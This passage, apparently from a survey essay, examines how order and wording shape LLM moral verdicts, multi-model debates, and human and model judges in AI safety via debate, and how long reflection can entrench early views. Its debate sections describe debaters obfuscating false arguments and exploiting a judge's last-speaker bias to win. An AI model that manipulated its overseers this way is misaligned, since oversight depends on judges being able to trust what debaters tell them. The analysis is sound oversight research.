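The last instruction was to consider the comparison that exposes the bias, yet it made the bias almost twice as common. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already given a tentative answer tends to defend it. Under the two instructions that reduced the bias, the model reasoned before committing to an answer, but part of the reduction came from the model choosing to intervene both times more often.

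In every question behind these figures, "no" meant leaving things as they were, so a model that simply tends to say no would appear to have omission bias. The small open models in the negation experiment did reject most statements, whatever the phrasing. Asking the driver "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would distinguish that tendency from omission bias, because "yes" would then mean doing nothing.

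### Which changes are irrelevant?

The rough test for order effects also works for wording. If the new wording added nothing relevant, a change in the verdict is an error. Labels, separators and the weather clearly add nothing relevant. Negation changes the meaning of the sentence, but it also determines how the answer should change. A model that accepts both "should" and "should not" is wrong about at least one of them, whatever the correct moral theory is.

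Point of view is a harder case because a first-person account comes from someone with a stake in the verdict. A sensible judge may doubt that the ex really said to keep the chair, whereas a neutral third-person account presents the remark as fact. The narrator's style may also show remorse or contempt, which a flat retelling removes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their retellings can subtly change how deliberate an act seems. Some sensitivity is therefore defensible, but if models were discounting self-serving testimony, a neutral retelling should mostly help the narrator. Instead, flips toward blaming the narrator outnumbered flips toward clearing them by about three to two. This result is not conclusive, because most of the original verdicts blamed the other party and so had more room to move against the narrator.

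The default can matter too. Many people think causing a harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who finds both outcomes acceptable might leave the decision to the friend with the deer, and so answer no both times without being confused. A default can even be evidence, as when surgery is already scheduled because a doctor thought it necessary. Omission bias is a fault in a model whose stated values concern only the outcome, or in one that gives the deer's suffering as its reason in one version and ignores it in the other.

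Other changes alter the facts, and then keeping the same verdict would be a mistake. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) studied dilemmas in which someone can do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. The researchers added that his death could prevent further crimes, described the hostages' terrified screams, or made the hostages "your family." They averaged the answers over both orders of the options and three question formats. With these changes, nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

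A survey of 132 people, most of them young Europeans, found shifts similar in size to the models' but different in pattern. People moved most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points), less when the description was emotional (10.5), and least when it spelled out the good consequences (8.3). The models, on average, moved most when the description spelled out the good consequences. Which pattern is better depends on one's ethics, since a strict utilitarian would give their own family no extra weight.

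The comparison matters for value extrapolation because it measures how well a model matches people's present verdicts separately from how well it tracks changes in those verdicts. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched people's choices in only 35 percent of the original dilemmas. Yet its shifts followed theirs fairly well when the researchers added consequences (a correlation of 0.52) or emotion (0.61). Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people in 50 percent of the dilemmas, but its shifts followed theirs less closely, with correlations of 0.40 for consequences and 0.20 for emotion. The survey had only 20 dilemmas, so these correlations are rough. Still, a model that reproduces what someone thinks now could be a poor guide to what they would think after learning more. Sauter and Schirmer could also make Llama 3.1 8B more or less sensitive to such changes by adjusting its internal activations,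 so developers may one day have to decide how sensitive a model should be.

### The storyteller chooses both

A person describing a dilemma chooses both the order of the reasons and the wording of the question. The shopper in the dollar store can mention her budget last and also ask "Should I cancel the order?" instead of "Should I buy the goods?" Suppose a model has a 33 percent chance of favoring the purchase, or odds of 1 to 2. An order effect of the size found in separate messages would multiply those odds by about 1.6, raising the chance to 44 percent. If a favorable wording had an effect of the same size, it would also raise the chance to 44 percent by itself. If the two effects multiply, together they would raise it to 56 percent, and the model would lean toward buying. Tests of one effect at a time would miss this shift, and the experiments on wording described here did not test wording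 and the order of reasons in combination.

The Reddit experiment slightly mixes changes in wording with changes in order. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the rewriting model insert friends' support for the narrator early in the story, and a self-justifying sentence at the beginning or the end. Differences between these cues may therefore partly reflect their position. Position probably matters less within a single post than in a conversation, since the recency effect in moral advice appeared mainly when the reasons came in separate messages.

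Counterbalancing could cover some of the combinations. Two orders, two points of view, "should" and "should not," and two defaults make 16 versions of one question. But an adviser can only rearrange and rephrase what it has been told. If the shopper never mentions the sweatshops, or the narrator leaves out what he said to his girlfriend before she got upset, none of the 16 versions will contain it. Training can make a model less likely to look for what is missing. The tournament that made a small model's choices steadier also made it slightly more willing to accept the user's framing. In a dispute between two people, the better remedy is to hear the other party, whose account will differ in wording, order and facts.

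## Models that speak in turn: order in moral debate

A second model can question a story that the first one accepts, but if the two answer in turn, it receives the first one's verdict before giving its own. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), who also ran the study that reworded Reddit posts, tested how much this matters in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*. They again used "Am I the Asshole?", choosing the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the main participants in more than 30,000 debates about who was to blame.

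Each model gave one of the forum's five verdicts and explained it in up to two paragraphs. In the simultaneous format, the models first answered without seeing each other's replies. If they disagreed, each read the other's reply and answered again. In the round-robin format, they answered one after another, so every speaker except the first had already read a verdict. A debate between two models ended when they agreed, or after four rounds. The models had instructions to treat the correct verdict as the top priority and not to adopt an incorrect one just to reach consensus.

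### Answering at the same time

The last column of the table gives the share of all dilemmas in which a model changed its first verdict.

| | Agreed in the first round | Never agreed | Changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

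GPT hardly ever changed its verdict, but its partners often did, so at least 60 percent of their initial disagreements with GPT ended with both models giving GPT's original verdict. This made the outcomes more lenient toward the narrator, because GPT blamed only the other party in 79 to 85 percent of dilemmas in the first round, compared with about 55 percent for Claude and 51 percent for Gemini.

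When the models' verdicts converged, their explanations did too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy, and measured how much the two models' values overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. When Claude and GPT began by disagreeing and ended in agreement, the overlap rose from 0.35 to 0.45. When they never agreed, it only rose from 0.29 to 0.30. Someone reading the transcript of a debate that ended in agreement would therefore see agreement about reasons as well as verdicts, even if one model had just given in.

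### Preference, inertia and conformity

To separate a model's own leanings from the influence of the debate, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a regression that gives every possible verdict v a score. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to choose that verdict:

score(v) = θ + φ + α × R + γ₁ × P + γ₂ × W

The first term, θ, is the model's baseline preference for v across all dilemmas, such as GPT's tendency to clear the narrator. The second, φ, is how strongly this particular dilemma favors v, whichever model is judging. R is 1 if v was the model's own verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Its weight, α, measures inertia, the tendency to keep one's last verdict. P counts how often v came up in earlier rounds, and W counts how many speakers have already chosen it in the current round. Their weights, γ₁ and γ₂, measure conformity, the tendency to follow verdicts already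 given. In the simultaneous format, W is always zero.

The table converts the estimates into factors that multiply the odds of choosing a verdict.

| | Model's own last verdict | Each mention in earlier rounds | Each earlier speaker in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

Suppose a model would otherwise be evenly split between blaming the narrator and blaming the other party, and the previous speaker has just blamed the narrator. GPT's chance of also blaming the narrator rises from 50 to 90 percent and Gemini's to 84 percent, while Claude's rises only to 51 percent. If GPT blamed the other party in an earlier round, its tendency to repeat its own verdict almost cancels this effect. GPT can therefore mostly keep its own verdict in one format and mostly adopt the previous speaker's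 in the other, because when it speaks second it reads someone else's verdict before it has given one.

The inertia estimates are harder to interpret than the conformity estimates. The regression has no term for how a particular model tends to judge a particular dilemma, so a model that repeats its verdict because it still weighs the facts the same way counts as inert. When the models judged the posts alone, GPT's verdicts matched its first verdicts in the debates 85 to 87 percent of the time, Claude's 71 to 78 percent and Gemini's about 54 percent. The models rank in the same order on inertia, so some of GPT's inertia may be ordinary consistency, although Gemini's low match rate also reflects how strongly it reacted to the debate instructions.

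### Answering in turn

The speaking order had a large effect on how quickly two models agreed.

| First speaker | Second speaker | Agreed in the first round, in turn | Agreed in the first round, simultaneously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | GPT | nearly 90% | 66% |
| GPT | Claude | 40% | 66% |
| Claude | Gemini | about 90% | 53% |
| GPT | Gemini | about 90% | 54% |

Claude agreed with GPT less often after reading GPT's verdict than without seeing it, even though a conformity factor of 1.05 would predict slightly more agreement. The regression averages over different partners, which may hide a tendency for Claude to push back against GPT in particular.

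Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran debates among all three models in all six speaking orders. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90 percent of debates ended after one round, whichever model came next. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, the group blamed only the other party in over 70 percent of dilemmas, but this tendency disappeared when Claude spoke second. In every order, the three models reached consensus on virtually all the dilemmas. Since these were the posts that most divided human commenters, this agreement is poor evidence that the verdicts were right.

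The researchers ran each debate only once, with the usual randomness in the models' answers. Before GPT had read anything from its partner, its share of lenient verdicts already differed by six percentage points between its two sets of simultaneous debates. Small differences between orders could therefore be noise, but the difference between 40 percent and 90 percent is too large to explain that way.

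Changing who speaks first also changes what the others write, so this is not strictly an order effect. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studied the same kind of change with factual questions. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model answered in turn for four rounds, and the group's answer was set by majority. When the two sides had started with different answers and the group chose one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8 percent of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8 percent if it spoke last. Accuracy fell much less, from 68.8 to 66.4 percent. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last restored almost half of its lost influence.

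Xu and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which the models wrote their views independently and the researchers then arranged those views in different orders. The later views had more influence. Models giving moral advice also favored the later reason when a user sent the reasons in separate messages. These results may be compatible if models give a lot of weight to whatever they have just read from someone else. This would favor the later of a user's two reasons, and also the first speaker's verdict when two models speak in turn, because only the second speaker has another model's verdict to read.

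The effect of speaking order doesn't always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debate in all six orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents started out further to the right when the Republican spoke first and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

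### Changing the instructions and the models

Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the simultaneous debates with instructions that made consensus as important as correctness. GPT changed its verdict about five times as often as before against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini, though still less often than either of them. The share of debates without agreement fell from 17.4 to 7.3 percent for GPT and Gemini, but hardly changed for Claude and Gemini. Some pairs swapped positions because each model adopted the other's verdict at the same time. More adversarial instructions raised the share of debates without agreement for every pair, to between 15 and 24 percent. Instructions can make models more or less willing to revise a verdict, but these tests don't show whether they would also stop GPT from following an earlier speaker, because the models answered simultaneously.

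The researchers also tested DeepSeek V3.2 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all of them open models. DeepSeek blamed only the other party in 91 percent of its first verdicts, even more often than GPT. When it does, a debate can reach a different verdict only if DeepSeek changes its own, so speaking order could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much DeepSeek conforms. None of the three main models reasoned at length before answering, and newer models that do may behave differently.

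### Debate with a judge

In these experiments the models were both debaters and judges, and they gained nothing by winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different form of debate as a method of oversight, for training AI systems on questions too complicated for people to answer directly. Two systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to find mistakes in the other's argument.

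"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

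The debaters in the original proposal choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experiments usually assign them opposing sides, to test whether a judge can identify the wrong answer when someone is defending it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, the prompt makes winning each debater's main objective and forbids conceding. A debater under these rules can't conform to the previous speaker as GPT did, but the order of the arguments can still influence the judge.

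### Where order enters a debate

Speaking order can affect who wins a debate even if the judge would reach the same verdict from the same evidence in any order. Irving and colleagues showed this with a game about images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and argued for different digits, one of them truthfully. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. The table shows how often the honest player won.

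| | Honest player moves first | Honest player moves second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar can change the claim | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 6 pixels, liar can change the claim | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 4 pixels, liar must commit to one digit | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, liar must commit to one digit | 87.4% | 90.4% |

The judge saw all the revealed pixels together, with no record of their order, so it could not favor the latest one. The second player had an advantage because it could react to the first player's moves. This advantage was 14 to 17 percentage points, but it fell to about 3 when the liar had to commit to a digit in advance. Stating the answers before the debate begins therefore reduces the advantage of moving second as well as clarifying the question.

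Whether the judge is a human or a language model, the last speaker may have a further advantage because nobody can answer the final statement. Irving and colleagues say that debate isn't working if, at the end, each new statement still swings the judge to the other side. They suggest checking for this by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. A model that judges a finished transcript may also be biased toward the answer listed first.

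Which point the debate pursues also matters, because a debate follows a single line of argument. The dollar-store shopper's case could become a dispute about working conditions or about what the event really needs, and the judge would hear different considerations in each.

Irving and colleagues suggest three ways to offset an advantage from speaking first or second. The debaters could speak simultaneously, or hold two debates with their roles reversed, which is a form of counterbalancing. The judge could also give one side a handicap, like the 6.5 points that compensate the second player in Go. These remedies make the debate fairer to the debaters, but the wrong side can still win.

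### How much order influences judges

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each read a debate between two models about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. People were right 63 percent of the time when the model accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. This 22-point gap is larger than the average shift of 8.6 points caused by the rhetorical tricks the experiment was designed to test, such as jargon and hidden fallacies.

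This suggests a primacy effect, but there were only four stories, and each had a fixed speaking order. The model accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories, and the other model spoke first in the other two. The results would look the same if the two stories the accusing model opened were easier to solve. Running each story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

Tests of models as judges show how often their choice depends on which option comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, the best model reversed its verdict in 24 percent of pairs and the worst in 53 percent, because they chose the same position both times. Choosing at random would reverse the verdict in 50 percent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*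 found inconsistent judgments in 25 to 76 percent of answer pairs for three small models.

Comparing summaries is simpler than judging a debate, where each side answers the other. The legal appeals that Suttle and Lillis gave to models are closer to a debate, and swapping the parties also changed some rulings by every model. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in online debates and found that their performance depended on how early or late an argument appeared. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect.

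A judge with these faults may still do better with a debate than without one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concludes that debate helps weak judges, although it counts position bias among the faults that matter when models judge transcripts. For questions with known answers, researchers can compare the judge's accuracy without the debate to its accuracy with the debate in both orders, to see whether the information the debate adds outweighs the error its order causes.

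### What newer protocols guarantee

A theoretical weakness of the 2018 proposal, separate from order, is that it assumes an honest debater has practically unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, but the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement and also addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments.

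Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She divides its possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but he can't find a factor, so he doesn't know which range to challenge. Alice can win the debate even though both of them know that her argument contains an error.

In the newer protocol, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. If Alice named the right direction, she earns more the further off Bob's estimate is.

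This removes Alice's incentive to obfuscate. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates that claim in the same way, he is off by about one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in this protocol, an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect to win against any estimator. They also prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can ensure that the prover does not gain, on average, by giving wrong answers. Alice, the prover, decides which claims the debate pursues, but no sequence of choices lets her gain reliably from a false argument. The human judge evaluates only the last small claim rather than a transcript in which someone had the final word.

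The argument must be stable, however, which means that small errors about the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.)

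The stability condition is hard to meet for close moral questions. Suppose nine equally important considerations bear on a choice and the majority decides. If eight favor the act, four of them would have to be wrong to change the outcome, and ρ is 2. If five favor it, one error is enough, and ρ is 5. An honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate moves to a smaller claim. With d = 2, the payoff is 1/8 in the first case and 1/125 in the second. The protocol's guarantee is therefore weakest when the considerations are closely balanced, which is also when order most easily changes a verdict.

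The theorem also treats human judgment as an oracle, a function with one fixed answer to each question. Someone who approves of the purchase after hearing the reasons in one order but disapproves after hearing them in the other doesn't fit this assumption. The designers could fix a standard order for the final question or combine the answers from both orders. This would give the protocol a definite target, but one that depends partly on their choice.

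### Does optimal play make order harmless?

Debate's stopping rule offers one defense against these worries. In the original proposal, a debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels sure. If strong debaters always find the best available reply, a bad argument should lose whether it comes first or last.

The defense works when the debaters can narrow their dispute to something the judge can check. A moderate bias toward the last speaker changes the winner only when the arguments are nearly balanced. Good debaters can often settle a factual dispute clearly enough that the bias doesn't matter, for example by looking up how long expedited passport service takes.

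However, the mathematical result behind the 2018 proposal is only that, for any problem in a very large class, it is possible to choose a judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. A given person or model may not be such a judge. If a judge always agrees with the last speaker, the speaking order determines the winner, whatever the last speaker says. Irving and colleagues accept that whether people judge well enough is an empirical question.

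The defense is harder to sustain for moral questions. Two debaters may agree that the sweatshop workers are mistreated, that the event needs supplies and that the shopper can't afford them elsewhere, and disagree only about how much each fact should count. Neither can prove the other wrong by revealing a fact, as a debater might by revealing a pixel in a debate about an image. Irving and colleagues write that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wonder whether arguments can move people away from initial moral sentiments that are wrong.

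Optimal play could then make the order effect worse. A debater trained to win against a judge who favors the last speaker would learn to save its most moving consideration for the final turn. A bias that reverses a modest share of verdicts in ordinary conversations could decide nearly every close case between skilled debaters. The opponent could warn the judge about the bias, but the last speaker could then tell the judge not to be swayed by the warning. Some evidence suggests that awareness helps. In the detective debates, people who correctly identified which side was using a rhetorical trick chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But only 30 percent identified it, and they may have been more careful readers.

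Such failures are harder to notice when there is no agreed answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), which tested debates on subjective questions, notes that its design cannot measure the judge's accuracy. Researchers can still measure whether the verdict depends on order by repeating the debate with the roles reversed.

Under the original proposal, judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. A debater could therefore argue that a moral question is unsettled because the judge's verdict changes with the speaking order. But a judge who favors the last speaker might do the same when judging this argument, so it would be safer to run the debate in both orders automatically and report when the verdicts differ.

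Debate can still help with the parts of a moral question that have checkable answers. If one side falsely claims that the workers' union has asked customers not to boycott the store, the other can show that the claim is false whether it speaks first or last. But neither side can check how much the workers' treatment should count against a well-supplied charity event, so a debate can settle that question only for a judge who would give the same answer whichever side spoke first.

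## Long reflection: when early differences fade and when they grow

The moral-advice conversations that showed a recency effect had at most five turns. Value extrapolation would involve far more thought, perhaps thousands of considerations on a single question. The problem is smaller than these short experiments suggest if later considerations erase an early order effect. But if they preserve or enlarge it, the experiments show only its beginning. Two simple calculations show how each outcome can happen.

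### When each consideration pulls the view toward itself

Put the dollar-store shopper's view on a scale from −1 (certainly don't buy) to +1 (certainly buy), and let her start at 0. A reason for buying counts as +1 and a reason against as −1. Each one pulls her view a fraction w of the way toward itself:

new view = old view + w × (consideration − old view)

With w = 0.3, a reason for buying moves her from 0 to 0.3. The reason against is now 1.3 away, and 30 percent of that distance is 0.39, so she ends at −0.09. In the reverse order she goes to −0.3 and then to +0.09. She leans toward whichever reason came last, and her two final positions differ by 0.18.

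Now suppose she hears the same five further considerations in the same order, whichever way she began. Each one moves her view 30 percent of the way toward a point that is the same for both starting orders, so 70 percent of the gap between the two possible views remains after each step. After five steps the gap is 0.18 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.03, whatever the considerations are. After twenty steps, less than a thousandth of the original gap remains.

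The effect of the early order fades, but the final view now depends on what came last. The last consideration has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147. The last five together make up 83 percent of the final view. If the shopper hears fifty equally strong reasons on each side in random order, weighing them equally would leave her at 0. Under this rule, her final view varies from one ordering to another with a standard deviation of about 0.42, and a list ten times as long would not reduce this variation.

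Moving her by a smaller fraction at each step can solve this. If the first consideration moves her 1/2 of the way, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on, they all end up with equal weight. A reason for and then a reason against take her from 0 to 0.5 and back to 0, and the reverse order also ends at 0. To follow this rule, she has to keep track of how many considerations she has already weighed. If the fraction shrinks too fast, for example by halving each time from 0.3 to 0.15 to 0.075, the first reason has the advantage. The gap between the two orders then starts at 0.21 and never falls below 0.18, because later considerations barely move her.

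The constant-fraction rule is a simple case of Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that, in this model, the same contrary information has more impact when the current belief is stronger. This is why the shopper overshoots. The reason against takes 0.39 off a view of 0.3, but it would have taken only 0.3 off a view of 0.

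The model also predicts no order effect when the evidence all points the same way, as Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) note in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. For example, suppose someone is 50 percent confident and hears two reasons in favor, one closing 30 percent of the remaining distance to certainty and the other 50 percent. Her confidence rises to 65 and then 82.5 percent in one order, and to 75 and then 82.5 percent in the other. Order effects of this kind should therefore be a problem mainly for questions with serious reasons on both sides, which are the questions that most need long reflection.

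### When the current view chooses the next argument

So far, the later considerations have come from outside. Someone who reflects alone has to look for them, and her current view can influence where she looks. A standard model of such self-reinforcement is the Pólya urn, which starts with one white ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another ball of the same color.

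White balls stand for reasons to buy, black balls for reasons not to, and the share of white balls represents the shopper's view. Each draw is an argument she finds, and the more reasons she already has on one side, the more likely she is to find another on that side.

If the first draw is white, the urn then contains two white balls and one black, so the white share is 2/3. The next draw raises this share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the expected share is still 2/3. The same holds at every later step, so the expected final white share is also 2/3. If the first draw is black, the expected final white share is 1/3. This difference never fades, and the color of the first draw ends up in the majority three times out of four.

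The share of white balls does settle down. Once the urn contains 101 balls, the next draw can change that share by at most about one percentage point. But if the shopper started again with one ball of each color, the share would be equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so her steady view doesn't show that she has found the answer.

The urn also satisfies order invariance. Drawing white then black leaves two balls of each color, as does drawing black then white, so testing the shopper with the same reasons in both orders would reveal no problem. Her path still matters because it determines which reasons she collects. Similarly, in Kelly's death penalty example, people who saw the statistics in opposite orders learned of different explanations.

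This kind of path dependence is hard for the person reflecting to detect. Suppose the shopper assumes that the arguments she finds are a random sample of all arguments. If she began with no idea of the true balance, Bayes' rule would give her an estimate exactly equal to the share of white balls. The record of draws from one urn also looks statistically the same as a record of random sampling, so she could tell the two apart only by running the whole reflection more than once.

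The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains why he doesn't trust his own extrapolated volition by imagining a series of future selves, each choosing the next change in his values. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2 wants to go further and cares more about animals, and Armstrong 3 asks why he should value humans above animals at all. Each question arises from the previous answer, so if Armstrong 1 had wanted to be more loyal to his friends instead, a later self might never have asked about animals.

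*Evidence Order Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that adults who realize their beliefs depend on what they learned first should look at all the evidence available now and correct for the order. It treats small random effects as tolerable if they balance out on average. This is good advice for a shopper whose view shifts as she goes through a fixed list of reasons, since she can write the list down and weigh it as a whole. It helps less with the urn, because rereading the list does not supply the reasons she never looked for. The urn's final share also averages 50 percent over many runs, but someone who reflects only once gets a single run, which can end far from that average. The post also argues that people can usually predict roughly how they would respond to what others have learned. To the extent that this is true, she could allow for some of the missing reasons without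 finding them.

### Regular and chaotic reflection

A similar distinction, from an online forum about AI alignment, is between "regular" and "chaotic" reflection. Regular reflection resolves moral uncertainty much as statistical inference resolves factual uncertainty. It converges, and the result doesn't depend on the path taken. Chaotic reflection happens when a thinker has several rules, including rules about how to revise rules, and tries to make them coherent. The result can then depend on which rule the thinker applies first.

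For example, suppose someone holds the principle that strangers abroad matter as much as neighbors, but also has a firm intuition that she should favor her neighbors. Her rules include dropping any principle that conflicts with a firm intuition and dropping any intuition that merely reflects distance. If she applies the rule about principles first, she drops the principle and then the intuition. If she applies the rule about intuitions first, she drops the intuition and keeps the principle, because nothing conflicts with it any longer.

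The worry raised on the forum is that reflection will begin chaotically even if it eventually becomes regular. The effects of a chaotic start fade within a few dozen steps if each new consideration pulls the view toward itself. If the view instead guides the search for considerations, the effects last, because the chaotic steps come when the urn is nearly empty and each draw counts most, and the regular steps that follow preserve their result. A commenter in the same discussion asks why a position reached through chaos should have any authority, since a later understanding might reinterpret everything that came before. Neither calculation covers that possibility, because both use the same rule throughout.

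### Ten rounds of moral discussion

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the researchers paired models from different families that had given opposite answers to a question, and told each to persuade the other. The models discussed the question for ten rounds and then answered it again. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that one model would fulfill and another would refuse.

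| | Changed its stated position after debate | Average shift on a 100-point agreement scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 19.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 |

When only the other model was trying to persuade and relied on facts and data, GPT-5 changed its position 72.7 percent of the time and Claude 27.2 percent. Claude's rate was low partly because it often refused to answer the safety queries. Some of the changes would also have happened in any rerun. Even so, GPT-5's starting view on a moral or safety question was a poor predictor of its view ten rounds later.

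Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. Stated positions changed early and then leveled off, as they would if each round closed a fixed fraction w of the remaining distance. If w is 0.3, half of the possible shift happens in the first two rounds and 83 percent in the first five. But an urn model also levels off, so this result doesn't show which process produced the shift.

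The models' behavior kept shifting as the conversation grew longer, even after their stated positions had stabilized. The researchers measured behavior by what a model did in a related task, such as whether it chose a vegan restaurant after a question about veganism. Someone who checked only a model's stated values could conclude that its reflection was over while its behavior was still changing.

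In a separate experiment, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered survey questions before and after. With conservative texts, the shift grew with the amount read. With progressive texts, it usually appeared early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned that way. The researchers then hid the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 percent of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and the rate was the same with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. The test was small, covering ten topics, but the general tone of the reading seems to have been enough to change the answers. That fits poorly with both calculations, which assume that views change in response to arguments about the question.

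Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately afterward and named their persistence and decay as open questions. They found that views move a great deal in ten rounds, but they didn't compare two orders of the same arguments, so their results don't show whether an early difference would survive.

### Does reasoning entrench the starting view?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied models reasoning by themselves. Their measure relies on a property of Bayesian reasoning: a thinker should not be able to predict the direction in which her own view will move. If she expects to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident now. The researchers fitted a line to many questions,

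change in belief = M × starting belief + constant,

and called the slope M the Martingale Score. A positive score means that higher starting beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones, so the views move apart. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

They tested six models on forecasting questions, decisions about whether to accept research papers, and opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. The ChangeMyView questions are the closest to moral reflection. With step-by-step reasoning on these questions, the score was positive and statistically significant for all six models under all three sets of instructions, ranging from 0.05 to 0.15 with an average of 0.103. At that average, if a model starts 20 percentage points higher on one question than on another, the next step of reasoning is expected to widen the difference by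 about two points.

The table compares this result with the two calculations. The last column assumes every step repeats the measured pattern, which cannot continue for long because beliefs must stay between 0 and 100 percent.

| | Each consideration pulls the view (w = 0.3) | Pólya urn | Measured on ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.3 | 0 | +0.103 |
| Early gap left after 5 steps | 17% | 100% | 163% |
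| Early gap left after 10 steps | 3% | 100% | 267% |

Taken at face value, the score suggests that early differences grow. Telling models to be critical of their own opinions hardly reduced entrenchment. The average score across all three types of question was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no special instructions. Having a model debate a copy of itself reduced entrenchment overall. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, had the lowest scores on ChangeMyView, at about 0.05, so newer reasoning models may also be less prone to entrenchment.

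However, the score compares different questions, not different orders of the same arguments. A model with overly cautious first impressions would also get a positive score. For example, it might start at 60 percent on a question where the evidence supports 90, and at 40 percent on one where the evidence supports 10, then reason correctly to 90 and 10. On forecasting questions, higher scores went with less accurate predictions, which suggests the high scores there usually came from faulty reasoning. He et al. found no such link for paper decisions, and opinions on ChangeMyView have no agreed answers to check against.

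The researchers measured belief by having GPT-4o read the reasoning and assign a probability after each step, with instructions to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The scores may therefore partly reflect how a one-sided argument persuades a reader, rather than how the view of the model doing the reasoning changed.

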